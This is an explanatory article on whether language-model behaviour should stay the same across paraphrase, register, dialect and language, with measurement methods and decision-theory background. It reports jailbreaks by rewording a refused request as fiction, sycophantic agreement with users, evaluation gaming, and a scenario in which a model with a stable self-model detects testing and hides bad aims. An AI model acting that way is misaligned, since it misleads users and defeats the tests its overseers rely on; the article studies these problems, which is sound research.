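# Invariance to wording, register and language as a goal for aligned AI behaviour beyond refusals

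## What surface form is and what invariance means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate a reply to a text called a prompt. People can word the same request in many ways, and the wording often affects the reply. A model's replies show invariance when a chosen property of them stays the same after the prompt is changed in a specified way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, care about invariance because a model that is honest or even-handed only under certain phrasings is hard to rely on.

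Suppose five people want to know whether vitamin C prevents colds.

- Plain: "Does vitamin C prevent colds?"
- Formal: "Please state whether supplementation with vitamin C confers protection against the common cold."
- Tentative: "Sorry if this is silly, but I was sort of wondering whether vitamin C might prevent colds?"
- French: "La vitamine C prévient-elle le rhume ?"
- With the user's preferred answer: "I'm fairly sure vitamin C prevents colds. Does it?"

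The verdict should presumably be the same for all five, since the medical evidence does not depend on who asks or how. But the French speaker should get a reply in French, the apologetic user may get a gentler one, and the user who already holds a view may get a sentence about that view. A definition of "the same answer" therefore has to specify in which respects the answer should stay the same, and under which changes to the prompt.

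Much of the interest in this question came from refusals. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, but users found that a model would often fulfil a declined request if they reworded it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that will not help build a bomb but complies with a request for realistic fiction about building one. It also describes a model that wrongly agrees with a user who mentions an opinion on a factual matter. In both cases the model responds well to the bare request and badly when irrelevant material is added, and the paper proposes treating both as failures of consistency. On that view, the idea extends to any behaviour that should not depend on how a request is worded, and most such behaviours do not involve refusal.

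### Kinds of surface form

Surface form is the way someone words a request, as distinct from what they ask for and the facts they give. The most familiar change of surface form is paraphrase. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as two units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. The amount of visible change is a poor guide to the change in meaning. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but share no words, while deleting one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Whether two wordings are equivalent often depends on context. "My dog is sick" can usually replace "My chihuahua is sick", but a vet working out a dose would want to know the breed. Changes of surface form can also be almost too small to notice, such as the minor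 spelling errors that *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists among the variations that can alter a model's output.

Register is the level and style of language, such as formal, casual or tentative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) distinguishes register, which varies across uses, from dialect, which varies across groups of users, so one person uses several registers in a day. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formality partly by Latinate vocabulary and by nouns with endings such as *-tion* and *-ment*. The formal version of the vitamin question has two of these nouns, "supplementation" and "protection".

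Dialect can affect how text splits into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, before the model processes any meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares sentences in Standard American English with versions in other dialects. The numerical representations of the paired sentences had similarities above 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, and were closer to each other than those of translated pairs. Yet many of the dialect versions broke into more tokens, so speakers of those dialects need a longer input to express the same thing.

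A sentence's grammatical construction can change while nearly all its words stay the same. "Is this a good paper?" can become the tag question "This is a good paper, right?", and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how such tags affect flattery in 106 models. Similarly, an instruction can be written as an imperative ("do X"), which issues a command, or as a declarative ("X is the case"), which states a fact, even where the content is identical. According to *Imperative Interference* (2026), the force of the imperative also differs between languages, so the same instruction affects a model differently in different languages.

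Format covers layout and the structure of the reply that the prompt requests. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares answers in ordinary chat with answers in JSON, a data format that computer programs can read. When asked to name a colour, Anthropic's Fable model never chose "cerulean" in chat and chose it every time in JSON. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that a change of format can completely replace one default answer with another.

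Translation changes surface form the most because it replaces every word, so an effect of language is easy to confuse with an effect of wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how models answered a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, first in its official wording and then in paraphrase. When the language changed, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, shifted by 2.125 points on the economic axis under the official wording but by only −0.031 under the paraphrase. Differences between languages persisted across the models overall, but a single figure for one model could come largely from the phrasing of the items.

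### Cues that carry information

The version that opens with "I'm fairly sure" fits the definition of surface form less neatly because it includes the user's belief along with the same question. A cue is a part or feature of a prompt that should not affect the behaviour in question, and the standard example is a hint at the user's preferred answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count two prompts as equivalent in meaning when they differ only in the preference the user reveals. Under that definition, any resulting change in the substance of the answer is a fault.

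Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, take a less strict view. They argue that a user's stated belief is evidence, though weak, and that the mistake is to give it more weight than it deserves. They took multiple-choice questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted that option far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, which looks like a response to the strength of the evidence. But the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and nothing in the claim itself justifies that difference.

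Even ordinary rewording can carry some information. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) points out that slang signals social distance and cultural belonging. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compare two instructions to a model that grades texts. One asks whether a response is "understandable", the other whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The literal meaning is the same, but the longer wording hints that a response may not be easy to comprehend, and a reader sensitive to hints might grade more strictly. The researchers draw on pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

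The line between form and content depends on the behaviour in question. The user's confidence about vitamin C may reasonably change how a reply explains the evidence, but it gives almost no reason to change the verdict. A new clinical trial described by the user could justify changing the verdict. When a user asks where to go on holiday, their preferences are among the facts the answer should depend on.

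### Invariance and equivariance

The formal definitions come from mathematics. Let x be a prompt, f the function that takes a prompt to a response, and g a specified change to the prompt. Pres and colleagues define invariance as

f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x.

Changing the prompt and then getting the response gives the same result as leaving the prompt alone. Equivariance means that the response changes too, in a specified way g′ that corresponds to the change in the prompt:

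f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)) for all x.

Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives an example of invariance and one of equivariance. Software that detects pedestrians should give the same result when the whole picture moves one pixel to the right, which is invariance. If a picture is turned by 90 degrees, software that changes its resolution should produce its usual output turned by 90 degrees, which is equivariance.

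As a text example, suppose g swaps the two options in the question "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4". The letter of the correct answer must change from B to A, so it is equivariant, while the number it stands for must remain 4 and is therefore invariant.

Language software was tested in both ways before chat models became common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied both kinds of test to programs that label text as positive or negative. One invariance test swapped place names in messages to airlines, which should not change the label, and Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of the time. A test with an expected direction added an insult such as "You are lame", which should not make the rating more positive, and the same program failed 34.6% of the time. Neither test requires knowing the correct label, because each only compares two outputs.

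A model can be invariant and still be wrong. One that answered "it depends" to everything would pass every invariance test. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a model might avoid contradiction by becoming uselessly cautious. Excessive invariance, the opposite fault to oversensitivity, is the failure to change a response when a change in the prompt calls for it.

Most changes of wording are less simple than swapping two options. No single function g produces every paraphrase of a question, so Pres and colleagues also define consistency using relations. Let R be a relation between two prompts, such as "these ask the same question", and S a relation between their responses, such as "these give the same verdict". Whenever R holds between two prompts, S must hold between their responses. A pair of responses scores −1 if R holds and S does not, and 0 otherwise.

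The choice of S matters most for free text. In a multiple-choice test, a program can compare two letters. Two good paragraphs about vitamin C will almost never match word for word, and a rule that demanded a match would punish the model for replying to a French question in French. The remedy is to choose a property of the response and require only that it stay the same. If v(y) stands for the verdict in a response y, the condition becomes

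v(f(g(x))) = v(f(x)).

For a question of fact, the property held fixed may be the verdict or the set of factual claims in the reply. For a political question, it may be the side the reply favours. Tone, length and language can then vary, unless there is a reason to fix them too.

### How a model produces its answers

The formulas so far treat a model as giving one response to each prompt. This is a simplification because of how developers build chat models. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the amount of training text at trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues texts but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a pretrained Llama model the words "The president of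 the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and unrelated facts about dates and treaties. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Lambert divides the further training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions by showing it example answers. Preference tuning adjusts whole answers towards those that people, or models standing in for people, rate more highly. Its best-known form uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The third method, a newer kind of reinforcement learning, rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Preference tuning is the most relevant to flattery. Shapira and colleagues point to earlier findings that raters prefer replies that affirm the user, so this stage can reward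 agreement even when the user is mistaken.

After each of these stages, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token rather than looking up one fixed answer per prompt. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In Barolo's example, a model continuing the phrase "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "women" 6%, with smaller shares for thousands of other tokens. Low values of a setting called temperature favour the most likely tokens in the draw, and high values spread the chances more evenly.

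Two runs of the same prompt can therefore disagree. Subasic and colleagues had models grade the same texts five times with nothing changed, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. At a temperature close to zero, agreement was 0.89, short of perfect because of small numerical variations in the computation. At 0.7 it fell to 0.39. A difference between one answer to the plain question and one answer to the formal question may therefore be due to chance.

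For a chat model, then, invariance is best stated for probabilities:

Pr[v(y) = "no" | x] = Pr[v(y) = "no" | g(x)].

The chance of a given verdict should be the same before and after the change. If a model answers "no" to the plain vitamin question in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 70 of 100 once the user has professed a belief, invariance has failed, even though most single pairs of answers would still agree. Pres and colleagues similarly require that the whole distribution of replies to a question stay approximately the same when only irrelevant facts about the user change.

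Researchers can also look inside the model at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. These differ from its weights, which are fixed after training. Each token starts as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that list using the surrounding tokens, and each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Two prompts can produce the same answer through different activations, so a model's output can be invariant even when its activations are not. Some training methods target the output, while others, including one that Irpan and colleagues introduced, target the activations.

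### Three behaviours that should not depend on form

Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming users because they seem to want it, when the content does not warrant it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured it in different ways, from agreement with false claims to endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts. A result on one measure may not hold on another.

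Political neutrality means favouring no side of a political dispute. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures this by whether people on opposing sides approve of a reply equally and as highly as possible. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance, and can only be approximated. Invariance is a weaker requirement than neutrality, since a model that leaned the same way in every language would still be invariant.

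Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that a prompt comes from a test and not from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In all six models examined, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that it affects what the models do. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "evaluation awareness" for the combination of recognising a test and acting on it. The two are worth separating because a model may recognise every test it meets and still behave as it would elsewhere. Behaving differently because a prompt appears to be a test is called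 evaluation gaming.

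## Which differences in a prompt should leave behaviour unchanged

The case for invariance rests on four premises, which concern what developers intend, what tests can establish, what users deserve and how easily people can reword a request. Each premise supports invariance for only some changes and some behaviours.

### The case for invariance

Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest, and the finished model answers plain questions accurately but slants its answers for users who sound hopeful. It can be argued that this model has not learned the intended disposition, even if it behaves as intended in most conversations, because its honesty depends on wording. That seems right for errors that lean in a consistent direction, such as towards what the user hopes to hear, but less convincing for random slips. An honest person who mishears a question may give a false answer without being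 any less honest, and a model that answers wrongly because a drug name is misspelled has probably made the same sort of mistake. The argument also assumes that the intended disposition ignores wording, which is true of accuracy but not of tact.

Invariance matters for testing because a test contains only a few of the wordings that people use. A test estimates how often a model answers honestly, averaged over the wordings its designers wrote. The average over users' own wordings can differ from this by as much as the gap between the model's highest and lowest honesty rates for any wording. For example, a model might be honest in 98% of replies to plain questions and 80% of replies to tentative ones. If half its users write tentatively, a test made of plain questions will give 98% when the true figure is 89%. If the model were equally honest under every wording, testing one wording would be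 enough.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) object in *SyPS* to sycophancy tests that use a single wording. They gave nine models the same situations in eight versions, which varied in features such as the user's confidence or distress. Some models affirmed users at a fairly steady rate across all versions, while others had a moderate rate in the neutral version but quite different rates in the rest. Testers could instead sample wordings from real use, which would give an accurate average even if a model's behaviour varied with wording. But the average would hide which users get worse treatment. Sampling also doesn't help if a model changes its behaviour when a prompt resembles a test, since every test prompt may have that resemblance.

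Fairness gives a reason that would hold even if testing were perfect. Developers presumably owe people the same honesty and care whichever dialect or language they write in. Pres and colleagues write their condition on irrelevant facts about the user in terms of a background b, which the chat history reveals, and a question q:

Pr(y | b, q) ≈ Pr(y | b′, q).

Here b′ is a different background and y is a reply. The condition applies only when the background is irrelevant to the task, because equal treatment sometimes requires different answers, as when tenants in two countries ask about their rights. A model that served everyone equally badly would satisfy the condition, so fairness requires a standard of good conduct as well as a comparison across backgrounds.

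Finally, rewording a prompt takes little effort. A salesperson who wants a favourable product comparison can try twenty phrasings and keep the most useful reply, but cannot so easily change the products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, counts resistance to manipulation among the benefits of clear rules. It also warns that following rules rigidly in unanticipated situations can lead to poor outcomes, and it generally favours judgement. How much the ease of rewording matters depends on what someone could gain by exploiting it. Few people would feign distress to get a gentler tone, and a model that was fooled would do little harm, but a model that changed its factual claims for anyone who sounded upset would be much easier to exploit.

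### Faults that show only in a comparison

Developers usually specify and score a model's behaviour one prompt and one reply at a time. Pres and colleagues argue that this makes many faults difficult or impossible to detect, because they appear only when replies to different prompts are compared. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story, and the model calls the prose vivid if the user mentions loving the story but overwritten if the user mentions disliking it. A fair critic could have written either reply, so it takes both to show that the user's opinion determined the verdict.

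"Impossible" is too strong for questions with a known answer. A reviewer who knows the evidence on vitamin C can spot a false claim in a single reply, but can't tell from that reply whether the user's stated belief caused it. The argument is strongest where a wide range of replies is acceptable, as with creative work, personal conflicts and political disputes, because a model can vary its replies within that range to suit each user without giving one that looks wrong.

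Pres and colleagues therefore score prompts and responses together, with a function φ built from the relations R and S:

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1.

The bracketed term is 1 when the implication inside is true and 0 when it is false, which yields the scores of 0 and −1 given earlier. For sycophancy, R links prompts that differ only in the preference the user reveals, and S links responses with the same meaning. Other choices of R and S require the response to change. For example, a model that accepts one of two contradictory statements should reject the other.

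Because replies vary between runs, the quantity to maximise is the average value of φ. In the earlier example, a model answers "no" to the plain vitamin question in 95% of runs, and in 70% once the user has professed a belief. If every other reply is "yes", a random pair of replies, one to each wording, disagrees with probability 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32, so the average φ is −0.32. A model that answers "no" in 70% of runs under both wordings is unaffected by the user's belief, but its replies disagree with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42, so its average φ is lower, at −0.42. The average therefore penalises randomness as well as sensitivity to a cue. Isolating the effect of the cue requires comparing answer rates, as the condition on users' backgrounds does.

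The score also doesn't show which of two mismatched replies is wrong, and a model that is consistently wrong can still get a perfect score. Pres and colleagues therefore propose combining φ with an ordinary training objective that rewards good answers.

They anticipate the complaint that φ only moves the difficulty into the choice of relations. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing a consistent response. This is plausible for S but answers the complaint less well for R. Someone must decide that a user's preference is irrelevant before declaring that two prompts which differ only in that preference deserve the same answer, and that decision is correct for a question about vitamin C but wrong for a holiday recommendation.

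In an appendix, Pres and colleagues consider whether consistency might be dangerous. One concern is that if people judge which responses are consistent, training will inherit the weaknesses of human feedback, including people's tendency to accept explanations that merely sound plausible. A deeper concern is that strong pressure towards consistency may favour a stable self-model, because one compact representation of "what I tend to do" is simpler than many unconnected habits. An AI with this self-model could more easily recognise that it is being trained or tested, and if its aims were bad, it could pursue them more effectively while appearing aligned.

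Pres and colleagues do not consider these concerns decisive. They expect models that behave consistently and describe themselves accurately to be easier to oversee, and they expect deception to be harder to sustain across a wide range of checks. This is less reassuring if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because it could then behave consistently throughout the tests and differently elsewhere. Pres and colleagues do not ask for perfect consistency, and they leave open the empirical question of when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

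### Wording as evidence

A more mundane objection probably has more force in everyday use, which is that wording often carries information the model needs. Let s be a fact about the user that the prompt does not state, such as the country they live in. If a good reply depends on s, the model has to estimate s from the prompt. Whenever

Pr(s | x) ≠ Pr(s | g(x)),

the best reply to x and the best reply to g(x) may differ, even if g changed nothing but the wording.

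The language of a question can indicate which country's law is relevant. A question in English about how much notice a landlord must give could come from dozens of countries. The same question in Portuguese most likely comes from Brazil or Portugal, and a reply that opened with English law would be unhelpful. OpenAI noted in the first version of its published rules for model behaviour, in 2024, that whether something is legal can depend on where the developer and the user are. But many people live in a country whose language they don't write in, so a careful reply would name the country it assumes. The language of the question should affect which country the reply starts with, but not what it says about that country's law.

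Hedging is harder because a hedge can qualify different things. "Sorry if this is silly" qualifies the act of asking and may only be polite. "I think the tablets were 50 mg, but I'm not certain" qualifies a fact the answer depends on, so the model should ask for the dose or cover the alternatives. A model trained to ignore all hedges would ignore the uncertainty about the dose as well as the apology.

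A model should reply more gently to a distressed user without changing its judgement of the facts. Huang and colleagues want a model to be "responsive in tone but stable in its core judgment", but in their tests, expressions of distress and requests for reassurance often made models more likely to side with the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar aim of acknowledging the feelings of users who express distress or ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

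The content of a reply may sometimes vary as well as its tone. The same notes, for example, describe training a model to point people in distress to crisis resources when appropriate. In a milder case from Askell and colleagues, a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. The diagnosis of the bug should presumably stay the same. In such cases, the reply can vary in which true and useful things it includes, but not in what it presents as true.

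### The framing debate in decision theory

Decision theorists have long discussed a similar requirement for human choices. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) calls it invariance, the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision-maker would regard them as such "upon reflection". The paper ranks invariance as one of the two most compelling principles of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many theorists have rejected the weakest principle, cancellation, under which a choice should ignore any circumstances where the options have the same outcome.

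People readily violate the principle. Tversky and Kahneman recount a study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 survive the treatment and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 people having radiation, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. The other group read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. In the first group 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The effect of the wording was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

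Another of their examples shows why this is a fault and not merely a curiosity. Respondents made two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Of 150 people, 73% chose a sure gain and a risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether they win or lose. When people were shown the combined gambles, they always chose the better one. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that invariance is an indispensable norm but doesn't accurately describe how people choose.

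The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that many framing effects are irrational but defends some of them. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He argues that they can be rational because each description brings out real reasons that the other obscures, and someone facing a complex decision should be sensitive to all of them.

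Bermúdez's critics accept that the reasons are genuine. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that he conflates preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their reading, Agamemnon values obedience and abhors murder, but has not yet formed an overall preference about an act that involves both. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, interprets the preferences as holding only when other things are equal. Lau adds that if frames are among the objects of choice, some framing effects can be rational without violating invariance, because the person is then choosing between different things.

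Bermúdez defends only people who know that two descriptions fit the same act, which excludes the lung-cancer respondents, who each saw one version. A chat model usually resembles those respondents, because it answers one wording without seeing the alternatives, so his argument offers little defence of ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, however, the facts were the same in both versions by design, and there is no such guarantee when two strangers word a question to a model differently.

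### A criterion for choosing what stays fixed

Both sides of that debate can agree that a difference in description matters when it supplies a reason. This suggests naming the property of the response at issue, listing the permitted reasons for it to change, and identifying the changes to the prompt that supply none of those reasons. The property should stay the same under those changes.

The earlier condition on probabilities needs only one addition. Let k(x) be the information that prompt x gives about the permitted reasons. Then, for every value a of the property v(y),

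Pr[v(y) = a | x] = Pr[v(y) = a | x′] whenever k(x) = k(x′).

In Pres and colleagues' notation, R relates prompts that have the same k, and S relates responses that have the same v. When k differs, the property is allowed to change, and sometimes it must. If the property is the verdict on vitamin C, a new clinical trial changes k, but translating the prompt or writing it in a formal register does not.

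The hard part is deciding which differences between prompts justify different replies, and two checks help. The first, which follows Tversky and Kahneman's appeal to reflection, is to place both prompts and both replies side by side and ask whether the difference between the replies still seems justified. The second is to ask whether the model could give its reason openly. "I have assumed Brazilian law because you wrote in Portuguese" is an acceptable reason, and the user can correct the assumption, but "I praised your story because you said you loved it" is not an acceptable reason.

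OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes a comparable division between default behaviours that change only when the user explicitly asks and those that can change because of contextual cues. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

Developers have good reason to make models ignore some cues that carry relevant information. A dialect may correlate with political opinions, but a model that tailored its politics to dialect would be treating the user as merely an example of a group. Pres and colleagues allow replies to follow the values of a user's group if the user has supplied or consented to the group profile, but they rule out inferring it from protected attributes.

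Reasons also vary in strength, which strict equality does not account for. A user's belief about vitamin C is very weak evidence, so it might justify a fall in correct verdicts from 95% to 94%, but it would not justify a fall to 70%. The table applies the criterion to four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Permitted reasons to change | Changes that supply no such reason | Must stay | May change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
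| Honesty | New evidence; a different question | Politeness, dialect, translation | The verdict on a factual claim | The vocabulary of the explanation |
| Sycophancy | A new argument; a different standard, such as a school essay instead of a journal article | The user's stated liking, distress or wish for praise | The assessment of the work | The gentleness of the criticism |
| Political neutrality | An explicit request to argue one side | Language, loaded terms, signs of the user's allegiance | The balance between the sides | The country from which the reply takes its examples |
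| Conduct under test | A relevant change in what the model has permission to do | Benchmark-style formatting, invented names | Whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits | Whether the model remarks that the prompt looks like a test |

The entry on political neutrality assumes that balance is the goal. OpenAI adopted roughly that goal in 2025, when it said its models should default to objectivity and not steer users to serve an agenda. A one-sided debate speech doesn't breach this goal if the user openly asks for one.

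Signs that a scenario is a test are the hardest difference to justify ignoring. They are relevant information, and a person who knew that nobody could come to harm might reasonably take more risks. But tests are useful only if behaviour in them predicts behaviour elsewhere, so these signs should not change what the model does. An operator can still state that the model is working in an isolated copy of a system and may delete files there. That changes the model's permissions, and the model can act on it without inferring whether it is being tested.

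## How sensitivity to wording is measured

To test whether a behaviour meets this criterion, researchers need prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter, and a method for comparing the replies. Ribeiro and colleagues published an early example, called invariance tests, in 2020. Later researchers put the same questions to language models using many different prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting alone could produce a 76-point spread in accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed how the models ranked. Most of this work measured whether answers were correct, but the same design suits any property that someone can label,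 such as whether a reply flatters the user.

### A paraphrase study step by step

A paraphrase study starts with a set of items and presents each in more than one wording. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used 285 English prompts in which a person or animal and an object face the same event. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The user asks which to deal with first, given that the other will stay in the water for another minute. The study measures whether the model attends first to the dog, which is in little danger, or to the device. Many prompts differ only in the species or person described, so Li and colleagues treat the 285 prompts as 34 independent scenarios when they estimate uncertainty.

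The next step is to write the variants, which Li and colleagues did by having Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each prompt once. It had to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, without adding hazards, moral rules or a third option. In one rewrite, the rain and a watercolour on a bench come before the dog, which came first in the original.

Researchers then have to check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, because the effect of a changed question will look like sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, independently compare each rewrite with its original. These judges assessed separately whether the two versions meant the same, whether the rewrite kept the constraints of the task, whether it was natural English and whether the wording had changed substantially. The last criterion is needed because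 near-copies would make any model look steady. Li and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any criterion, regardless of how the tested models answered it. This left 262 prompts covering all 34 scenarios. Li and colleagues also read 50 rewrites and found no changes of meaning.

They then sampled four replies to each rewrite from each of four models, labelled which side each reply put first, and compared the results with those for four existing replies to each original. The table gives the percentage of replies that put the person or animal first.

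| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift, but this doesn't show that there was none. For Jev, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of nearly 10. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the written replies to the rewrites, while other models had labelled most of the replies to the originals. This difference probably matters little when the label is as simple as which action comes first. A bigger limitation is that the table compares averages, which can stay the same while the answers to individual prompts change.

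### Scores that compare within items

Huang and colleagues' sycophancy study, which put each situation to models in eight versions, uses a score that avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues label each reply s = 1 if it is sycophantic and s = 0 if it is not. For an item with K variants, their Sycophancy Prompt Sensitivity Score (SPSS) is the average difference between labels over all pairs of variants:

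SPSS = Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / [K(K − 1)/2], summed over all pairs i < j.

If m of the K replies are labelled sycophantic, m(K − m) pairs have different labels. Eight variants form 28 pairs. If three replies are labelled sycophantic and five are not, 3 × 5 = 15 pairs differ, and the score is 15/28, or about 0.54. The maximum for eight variants is 16/28, or about 0.57, when the labels split evenly. A model's score is the average over its items.

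SPSS does not show whether a model's replies are mostly sycophantic or mostly not. A model with five sycophantic replies out of eight gets the same score as one with three, and a model that is sycophantic in all eight versions scores zero. SPSS therefore has to be read alongside the rate of sycophancy.

With only two versions of each item, one with a cue and one without, it is easy to keep track of direction. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, do this for questions where the cue hints at a wrong answer. Let b(x) be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer to question x when the cue is present, and 0 otherwise. Let u(x) be the same without the cue. Over n questions, the switch rates are:

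towards = (1/n) Σ max(0, b(x) − u(x))

away = (1/n) Σ max(0, u(x) − b(x))

total = (1/n) Σ |b(x) − u(x)| = towards + away

Subtracting the average of u from the average of b gives the towards rate minus the away rate, so switches in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a cue makes a model switch to the hinted answer on five questions out of ten and away from it on the other five. The model gives the hinted answer five times with the cue and five times without it, so the difference of averages is zero. The total switch rate is 1, because every answer changed.

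A model's accuracy can stay nearly constant across prompt templates while its answers to individual questions change. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models under 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point across templates. But when people checked its answers to 50 of the questions, only 86% of the questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The rest were right under some templates and wrong under others, but these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Across samples from six benchmarks, the share of questions with consistent results was 73%.

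### Separating sensitivity from chance

Like Pres and colleagues' average φ, scores that compare within items penalise randomness as well as sensitivity. Suppose a model ignores wording completely but gives a sycophantic reply with probability p every time. Two of its replies differ if the first is sycophantic and the second is not, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The expected pairwise difference is therefore

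2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the expected score is 0.5, just below the 0.54 of the worked example. A model that chose each reply by coin toss would score 0.54 or more on 71% of eight-variant items. Its towards and away switch rates would each be p(1 − p), or 0.25. The two rates cancel in a difference of averages, which is the one advantage of that cruder measure.

Sampling each wording repeatedly separates the two sources of disagreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates under two wordings. Replies to different wordings disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Replies to the same wording disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) for the first wording and 2p₂(1 − p₂) for the second. Subtracting the average of these last two from the disagreement between wordings leaves

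(p₁ − p₂)²,

which is zero only when the rates are equal. In the earlier vitamin example, with rates of 95% and 70%, replies to different wordings disagreed with probability 0.32. Replies to the same wording disagree with probability 0.095 and 0.42, or about 0.26 on average. The remaining 0.06 is the square of the 25-point gap, so about four-fifths of the disagreement was chance.

The number of replies needed depends on the claim. If the true rate is p, an estimate from n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near one half, this is 25 percentage points with four replies and 5 with 100. Four replies per prompt can be enough to estimate an average over 262 prompts, but not to draw a conclusion about any one prompt.

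Researchers studying benchmark scores make a similar separation using variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into the variance of the expected score between questions and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The second part can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation within a single model accounted for between 10% and 34% of the variance in output.

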